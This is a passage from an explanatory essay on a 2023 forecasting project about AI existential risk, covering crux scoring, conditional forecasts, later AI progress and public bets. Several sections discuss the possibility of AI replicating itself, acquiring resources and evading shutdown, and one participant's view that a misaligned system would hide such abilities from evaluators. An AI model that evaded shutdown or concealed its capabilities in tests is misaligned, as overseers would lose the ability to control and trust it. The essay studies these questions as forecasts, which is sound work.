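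The median concerned participant spent well under half as much time on the project as the median skeptic. This also matters, because people can give different answers when they think for longer. The concerned group's answers to one question, whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people by 2030, changed substantially when they spent about an hour on it instead of ten minutes. But the concerned participants were experts who had thought about AI risk for a long time before the project began, so their hours on it understate their preparation.

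It is also unclear how much a figure like 0.1% means. As part of its work on the tournament, the institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, though they had been shown no arguments about AI. When the researchers removed the lowest example, several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps only to indicate that they thought the risk was very small. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, whose answers may change less. But a difference between 0.10% and 0.12% is tiny compared with the effect that the form of a question can have.

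The superforecasters' track record doesn't settle whom to believe either, because they earned it on questions that stay open for months. In one study of their accuracy, the average question was open for 214 days, whereas the question about existential catastrophe had 77 years to run. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of questions about world politics, though they did much worse than they did over two years. Nobody has a track record beyond 25 years, and several participants on both sides said that their own numbers were very rough.

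## Which questions would have changed the forecasters' minds, and by how much

By the end of May 2023 the two groups had hardly changed each other's minds, but they had estimated what might change them later. For each of the 33 quick questions and four longer ones, participants gave the chance that some event would happen, in nearly every case by 2030, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. From these answers and each person's overall forecast, the organizers worked out the risk if the event didn't happen, then used the results to score every question as a possible crux.

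### Value of information

A question's value of information is how much a person expects its answer to change their forecast on another question, here whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues base their measure on the log score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance scores log 0.2, or −0.70, if it happens, and log 0.8, or −0.10, if it doesn't. Scores nearer zero are better. The value of a question is the improvement in score that a person can expect from learning its answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event, the formula is:

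Value = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here gives the expected benefit of changing a forecast from p to q if q is right.

In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. The move to 28% has a value of 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80), or 0.00797. The same calculation for the move to 15.7% gives 0.00267. Weighting these values by 35% and 65% gives the question a value of about 0.0045.

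That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Learning this would move Alice's forecast to 100% or 0%, which is worth 0.217 to her. The crux is worth about 2% of that maximum.

A question that would move Alice's forecast up by eight points or down by four has a value of only two percent because the value grows roughly with the square of the shift. A question that moved her twice as far would be about four times as valuable.

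Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The second change still has almost nine times the raw value, but the first is about six times as large as a share of each person's maximum. Someone at 0.1% has a maximum of only 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%, because a person who is nearly certain has little left to learn. The share of the maximum is therefore better for comparing the two groups.

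### The best questions for each group

The table lists the questions with the highest median value for each group, except one about economic growth by 2070. The scores are median shares of the maximum.

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
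| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
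| Will a developer try to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power? | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| Will AI, acting on its own, heavily influence a democratic election? | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Will the United States and China belong to an international body on AI safety standards? | 0.71% | 0.03% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah), four of whom took part in the dialogues of 2021. Their opinions mattered more to the median concerned participant than anything else on the list and didn't matter at all to the median skeptic. The skeptics' best question was about the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and the concerned group would take some notice if those superforecasters became worried.

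Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that something convincing had happened by 2030. These questions are therefore rather unhelpful as cruxes, because they don't identify what the convincing thing would be. On the superforecaster question, most of the skeptics were also partly forecasting their own future opinions, because they were among those superforecasters.

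Otherwise, the concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technology and AI seeking power in practice. The skeptics' questions fit their view that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that theoretical arguments need support from real examples.

Besides this interest in their peers' opinions, the groups shared a weak crux, the question about replication and shutdown. By share of the maximum, it was the skeptics' second-best question and among the concerned group's top five. Rosenberg and colleagues report no overlap between the groups' top cruxes beyond their peers' opinions, which is true when questions are ranked by raw value. The rankings differ because some skeptics' forecasts were so close to zero that no question could have much raw value for them.

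The two groups also disagreed about how much the skeptics would learn from it. The median skeptic put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The organizers recalculated the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's chances but keeping the skeptics' own forecasts for each outcome. This raised the question's median raw value to the skeptics about 120-fold.

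With only eleven people in each group, a question can rank highly by chance. The organizers checked for this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, with repeats allowed. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. The superforecaster question ranked above each rival question in about three-quarters of the skeptic samples, but the order of many other questions was mostly due to chance.

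Group medians also understate how useful the questions were to individuals, because people often differed on which question was most useful. The median participant's own best question scored 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptic group. A skeptic with a 1% forecast would get roughly the 9.53% score from an event with a 20% chance of happening, if their forecast would rise to 3.4% when it happened and fall to 0.4% when it didn't. Both scores are probably too high, because when a person makes over thirty rough estimates, the one with the largest effect is likely to be one they happened to exaggerate.

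### Questions that made no difference

Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each group considered this question irrelevant to the risk, although people often discuss faster growth as an early sign of powerful AI. Many forecasters didn't think 4% would be very surprising, and one pointed out that the economy had grown that fast during the internet boom of the late 1990s.

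Another question was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%, the widest gap between the groups' medians on any of the questions. Yet learning the answer would not change either group's median on the main forecast, 21% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics, so the question wasn't a crux for either group.

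A value of zero may also result from two effects that cancel out. Mandatory testing might make AI safer, but a government might impose it only because AI had become alarming. Most participants seem to have imagined a world in which the event had happened, including whatever had caused it, so their answers don't show whether they thought testing itself would help.

In other cases the wording of the question may have been at fault. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk, but the question asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in different fields. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another called their own forecast essentially meaningless because so much depended on who judged the examples.

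### Red flags

Red flags, the unlikely events that would greatly change a forecast, involved much larger shifts. The biggest one for the skeptics was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would have to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. If both happened by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so the skeptics expected to learn little from the question beyond the fact that the disasters hadn't happened.

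Evidence that AI could replicate and evade shutdown would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, and proof that AI had swung an election on its own initiative would raise it at least as much. Both findings would contradict the skeptics' expectation that AI will stay under control for a long time.

A war between major powers was both a red flag and a top crux for the concerned group. They gave it an 11.5% chance, and it would raise their median forecast to 40%. A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median to 2%, but they thought it only 5% likely. The median skeptic also thought it 5% likely but wouldn't change their forecast if it happened. A language model that provably never described violence would lower the concerned group's median to 8%, mainly because several members thought that proving this would require a much better understanding of how such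 models work.

Someone with a very low forecast can't expect to see much evidence that would raise it sharply. If their forecast is 0.1%, they can't consistently think it has more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The skeptics' expected updates were therefore small partly because they started so low, and would have been small whatever questions the organizers chose.

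### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer together. The value of discrimination measures how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between them. A question whose answer should narrow the gap is a convergent crux, and one whose answer should widen it is a divergent crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. In 2030 they will agree almost completely, so the question achieves over 99% of the maximum. This is a perfect double crux expressed in probabilities, and the project found no question close to it.

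The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating in the outside world. This question, in its quick or longer version, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

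Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, they need a single probability for "yes", so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives about 22%. The plain weighted average is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap.

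Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly different figure, 21.48 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They add up what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This sum equals the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds. For Blake and Yael it is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". The weighted average of the last two is about 0.466, which is 5.35% lower than the current value, and reducing 22.7 points by 5.35% gives 21.48.

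Most of this reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing has happened by 2030. Blake's forecast would hardly change either way. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", but thought a "yes" only 1% likely, so that reaction adds little to the expected convergence.

The expected gap also depends on whose probability of "yes" the calculation uses. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9. Only Blake has reason to expect Yael to come closer, because the expected convergence comes from giving weight to Blake's belief that the evaluators probably won't find anything.

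The other participants' updates varied widely. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5% after a "yes", fearing that an AI could spread like a virus that nobody could find. James, also a skeptic, wasn't convinced that the three abilities would lead to disaster, since a model might barely have them and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. Ume, who was concerned, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned system with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so one that revealed them was probably aligned.

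### Questions that would push people further apart

The strongest divergent crux was the one about the five alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Riley, a concerned forecaster who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at one in a billion. Riley gave a 20% chance that three of the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change. Claire's forecast seems to be the one that a skeptic later corrected to one in a million, which would barely affect the result.

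Claire put the chance that the researchers would change their minds at only 1%, so the combined probability is about 5%. The researchers will therefore most likely stay worried, which would make Riley slightly more worried and widen the gap. On the logarithmic measure, the gap should grow by 10.33%, to about 33 points. As with Blake and Yael, this result depends on combining the pair's probabilities, here Claire's and Riley's. By Riley's own estimate, the expected gap stays at 30 points.

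Of the nine skeptics who answered this question, seven would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". He didn't see why he should follow them later if they couldn't convince him now, but he said it would depend on their reasons.

The longer-term question about economic growth was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, far more than any question about 2030, but only 0.02% to the median skeptic. This question was divergent for a different reason, which was that the two groups disagreed about how likely such growth was. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group.

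Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent, who was concerned, would forecast 60% after explosive growth and 13.9% without it, because he thought AI powerful enough to transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. Stella, also concerned, would forecast 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. She had noticed that the resolution criteria excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

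### How far to trust conditional forecasts

All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make such forecasts accurately, and their staff often found it hard to produce or understand them.

The answers could change a lot when people thought for longer. In the quick version of the question about escalating disasters, the concerned group's median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%. In the version that took an hour, it was 17%, which was below their starting forecast, so the disasters would have made them less worried instead of more. One concerned participant would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. For the median skeptic, the question about replication and shutdown was worth 0.05% of the maximum in the quick version and 0.90% in the longer one.

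The organizers' method also magnified small errors, because they asked only for the forecast if the event happened and calculated the forecast if it didn't. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event is 80% likely. If they say the event would raise their forecast to 27%, their forecast without it must be 17%. If they say 26%, it must be 21%. A one-point difference in a rough guess becomes a four-point difference in the calculated figure.

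Some people gave inconsistent answers. For example, a person can't put the risk at 1% while giving a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 50%, because 10% of 50% is already 5%. The organizers asked people to fix such errors, though this couldn't catch answers that were consistent but wrong. They dropped six of the 647 sets of answers because they remained inconsistent, and another seven because they implied complete certainty about the catastrophe if the event didn't happen. The thirteen dropped sets were only 2% of the total, but up to four came from the superforecaster question, the skeptics' best crux.

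There is some evidence that participants misjudged what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often expected specific AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet three of them lowered theirs because AI risk was getting more attention that spring. Perhaps they were reacting to the general change in attitudes, which no question about a specific policy would have captured.

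Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless case that only technically counts. They would then give very different conditional forecasts, even if they would react the same way to the actual event.

Researchers can test whether AI systems know their own cruxes, because a model can make the same forecast many times. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree. It then compared finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements, and grouped cruxes that amounted to the same question. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and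 actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random. For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Before one game, a model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Most of the models that made the predictions were small. The test also counted every crux equally, so the ones they missed may not have been important. People may know themselves better than these models do, but each participant in the 2023 project gave only one set of forecasts, so nobody could check their cruxes in this way.

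Another approach is to measure how much beliefs move when a question is actually answered. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose cruxes for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before each crux was settled with its average in the 24 hours after. Only one of a crux's two possible answers can be observed, so this method can't measure the value of an individual crux, but the average over many questions shows how good a model is at finding them. According to Reber and colleagues, the best model's cruxes had an average value of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random. That is roughly 2% of the one-bit maximum for a question at even odds.

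Rosenberg and colleagues had no earlier study to compare their scores with. Compared with the market results, a crux scoring 1 or 2% of the maximum looks fairly ordinary, even though the markets concerned much nearer events. Several such questions might also have a larger effect together than any one has alone. The 5% reduction for Blake and Yael is the effect of one question. The combined effect is unknown because the organizers never asked for forecasts that assumed several answers at once.

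## What has happened since to the questions chosen as cruxes

In 2023 the participants guessed how the answers to their questions would affect their views, and some answers are now coming in. Most of the questions run to 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute expects to settle them. The verdicts in this table are therefore a reading of the evidence up to December 2026, not the institute's rulings. "Not met" means the event hasn't happened yet, and "undecided" means the evidence doesn't settle it. The last two columns give each group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100, with the concerned group first.

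| Event (by 2030) | Chance given in 2023 (concerned / skeptics) | Verdict | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | Met | 20% / 0.12% | 23.75% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes long programs without bugs | 65% / 70% | Undecided | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | Undecided | 26% / 0.20% | 21% / 0.10% |
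| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | Undecided | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | Undecided | 25% / 1.00% | 22.78% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | Not met | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | Not met | 10% / 0.05% | 25.79% / 0.11% |

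### A Millennium Prize problem

The mathematics question asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. Rosenberg and colleagues considered AI responsible if people had found the "key pieces of a solution" by prompting it, and researchers at Open Philanthropy would judge whether they had. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. The table lists the question as met, assuming the solution holds up.

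Few people expected this result so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for a result of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In 2023 the skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did, so the skeptics forecast this question better.

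The participants' own forecasts implied that the news should have changed very little. The two groups' medians are 19.9 percentage points apart if AI solves such a problem and 23.65 points apart if it doesn't. The concerned group's median is lower after a "yes". That may not reflect anyone's reasoning, because different people may hold the median forecast in each case. But it makes some sense given the 2021 dialogues, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that superhuman mathematics could be safe. Nobody seems to have asked the 22 participants whether they reacted as they had predicted, which would be an easy test of their conditional forecasts.

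### The questions still open

The coding question was whether AI would "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. One relevant measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. Ten thousand lines usually take a programmer weeks, and a system that fails one time in five isn't reliable. But the result is already out of date, and METR didn't design its tasks to answer this question. Both groups thought a "yes" more likely than not. A "yes" would leave them further apart than a "no", because only the concerned group would become more worried.

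The forecasting question describes a 2030 contest in which an AI system and ten superforecasters answer the same 100 questions. Half the questions have long runs of past data, such as the price of oil, and half don't, such as who will win a small town's mayoral election. The AI has to beat the median of the ten, which is harder than beating one good forecaster because individual errors partly cancel out.

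AI might well win that contest today. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy on the institute's own benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. That month, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander thought the very best people were still slightly ahead and expected parity in about six months. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considered AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions, though he didn't know how far the skill extends to other kinds.

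One reason for caution about the benchmark is that forecasters see a prediction market's price before answering some of its questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than that price, and that none beat it after adjusting for the number tested. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore show only that both stayed near the market price. A clear win for AI in 2030 would double the median skeptic's forecast, to 0.20%.

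The question on testing was whether the US government would implement regulation "requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's models concerned who could use them after their release. Neither the order nor the directive was a general rule that companies must test before deployment. The answer will show which group understood American politics better, though it won't change either group's median. A "yes" would favor the concerned group's judgment by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favor the skeptics' by 4.5 to 1.

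The replication question, the best convergent crux of 2023, has demanding resolution criteria. A model must show all three abilities in real conditions or close simulations of them, and its plans for copying itself must work without direct human help. If evaluators disagree, a panel will determine what most of them believe.

METR, under its earlier name, had tested a version of GPT-4 shortly before the 2023 project and judged it ineffective at replicating by itself. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, but did not yet consider them a credible threat. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither finding is much evidence about those of late 2026. The question's wording also lets evaluators set their own standard for how effective a model must be. A model that survives because nobody looks for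 it is much less alarming than one that survives a determined search. Even if the answer were "yes", the median skeptic's forecast would still be 24 points below the concerned group's.

The two questions about peers' opinions can't be settled yet either. If fewer than three of the five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would be about 32%. Christiano, one of the five, now wants a pause, which suggests that he has not become less worried.

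### How well people forecast AI progress

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but models scored 94% by September.

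The record is less one-sided than his title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on simple computer-use tasks, where the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now.

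In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. These covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Four were about tests of AI ability, including the Mathematical Olympiad, and AI did better on all four than either the domain experts or the superforecasters expected. On average, the domain experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

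The results on all four tests favor the experts' view of AI progress. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the experts gave the actual result a 25% probability and the superforecasters gave it 7.2%, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The ratios for the other three tests are between about 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this assumes the tests were independent. All four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than one test alone.

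Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps people tend to expect fast progress in the field they work in, and AI happened to progress quickly.

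Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. So the skeptics' starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly is good in general, but it worked badly for AI benchmarks.

### What similar forecasters expect now

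Superforecasters and experts now differ less about how important AI will be by 2040. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to repeat a forecast from nine months earlier, using a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference.

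If a majority of the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the median superforecaster now expects this to happen by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. Superforecasters also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030. Even these dates may be too late, since both groups expected a time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and the Mythos preview had nearly reached it before the survey closed.

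The superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters, too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031.

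Forecasts of much larger catastrophes don't show the same rise. In 2022 the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave 5%, despite four years of unexpectedly fast AI progress. The panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

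### From progress to catastrophe

The 2026 panel's answers give a reason to put more weight on the catastrophe forecasts of people who were right about AI progress, because the experts' estimates of the risk were higher if progress was fast. The median expert puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses so fast that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

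This would make the pace of progress a strong crux by the measure used in 2023. If only these two outcomes are possible and one expert holds all the median views, including the overall 5%, that expert must give rapid progress a 37.5% chance. Learning the answer would be worth about 8% of the maximum on that measure, compared with 2.43% for the concerned group's best question about 2030. The comparison favors the newer question, since rapid progress on this definition is a far bigger event than proving a theorem or writing a program without bugs. Still, it suggests that narrow milestones made poor cruxes partly because each revealed little about the general pace.

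Fast progress isn't necessarily a reason for the skeptics to move close to the concerned group. If the median skeptic's final forecast of 0.12% rose fivefold to 0.6%, the concerned group's 20% would still be 33 times as high. The skeptics gave their low forecasts even though they expected AI to become powerful. Their median chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Many of them thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that society would respond to the danger, and a score on a mathematics test doesn't refute either belief.

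Some mistakes about the pace of AI progress should still change a skeptic's forecast of risk. Skeptics who expected both slow progress and a low risk of catastrophe because the world usually changes slowly have learned that this assumption can fail badly for AI, and they ought to become more worried. Those who thought the risk was low because people on remote islands would be hard to reach have much less reason to change their forecasts. Both reasons were common, so how much a skeptic should update depends on how heavily their forecast relied on each. The assumption of slow change has also held up better for the economy than for AI research, which gives skeptics some grounds for keeping it for society while dropping it for AI itself.

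A simpler argument is that accurate forecasters have good judgment, which should also apply to catastrophe. The 2022 tournament offers no support for this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. But the test could easily have missed a real relationship, because the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

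Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the risk estimates of whichever group proves right about 2030. Forecasts of actual harm would be better evidence than forecasts of test scores, because harm is closer to catastrophe. One of the 2023 questions asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The median concerned participant gave this a 17% chance and the median skeptic 3%. Such an event would favor the concerned group by almost 6 to 1, but its absence would favor the skeptics by only about 1.2 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely.

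## Public bets on AI milestones and on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute paid the 2023 participants by the hour, and they lost nothing if their forecasts turned out wrong, whereas a bettor who is wrong loses the stake. The two sides of a bet must also agree on resolution criteria, a deadline and odds, which people can leave vague in a dialogue.

### What the odds reveal

If both people in a bet are trying to make money, the odds put a bound on each person's probability. Someone who stakes A to win B should expect a profit if they think their chance of winning is greater than A/(A + B). In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt Ellen stakes $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The threshold is 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%, so the stakes imply only that Ellen's probability is above 16.7% and Abramovitch's is below it. Two people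 at 17% and 16% could have made the same bet, and so could two people at 90% and 1%. Ellen and Abramovitch also published their estimates, which were about 25% and 4%.

A bet at long odds can reveal a lot about what one person believes but almost nothing about what the other does. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announce a bet. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage should accept these odds only if he thinks AI has more than about a 91% chance of passing, but Marcus could think the chance was 90% and still expect to come out ahead.

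In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. That forecast is now nearly two years old, and the bet has another year to run. The bet is about a milestone, since its terms cover only what AI can do, not the consequences.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano published the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the last of the six, below 4%.

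The winner would get "epistemic credit" rather than money. Christiano measured this credit in bits by comparing the probabilities each man had given to the actual result. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as exactly 16%, against Christiano's 8%, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. No gold would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally and took this literally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal. A reader objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested an increase of about 5% instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote.

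He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take it as a sign that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the steady growth of machine learning does.

By these numbers, he expected to learn little about takeoff. If a gold medal had an 8% chance and would raise his estimate from 30% to 50%, then the absence of one had to lower it to 28.3%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30%. On the measure Rosenberg and colleagues used in 2023, the Olympiad scored about 1.25% of the maximum for him, slightly below the concerned group's best questions.

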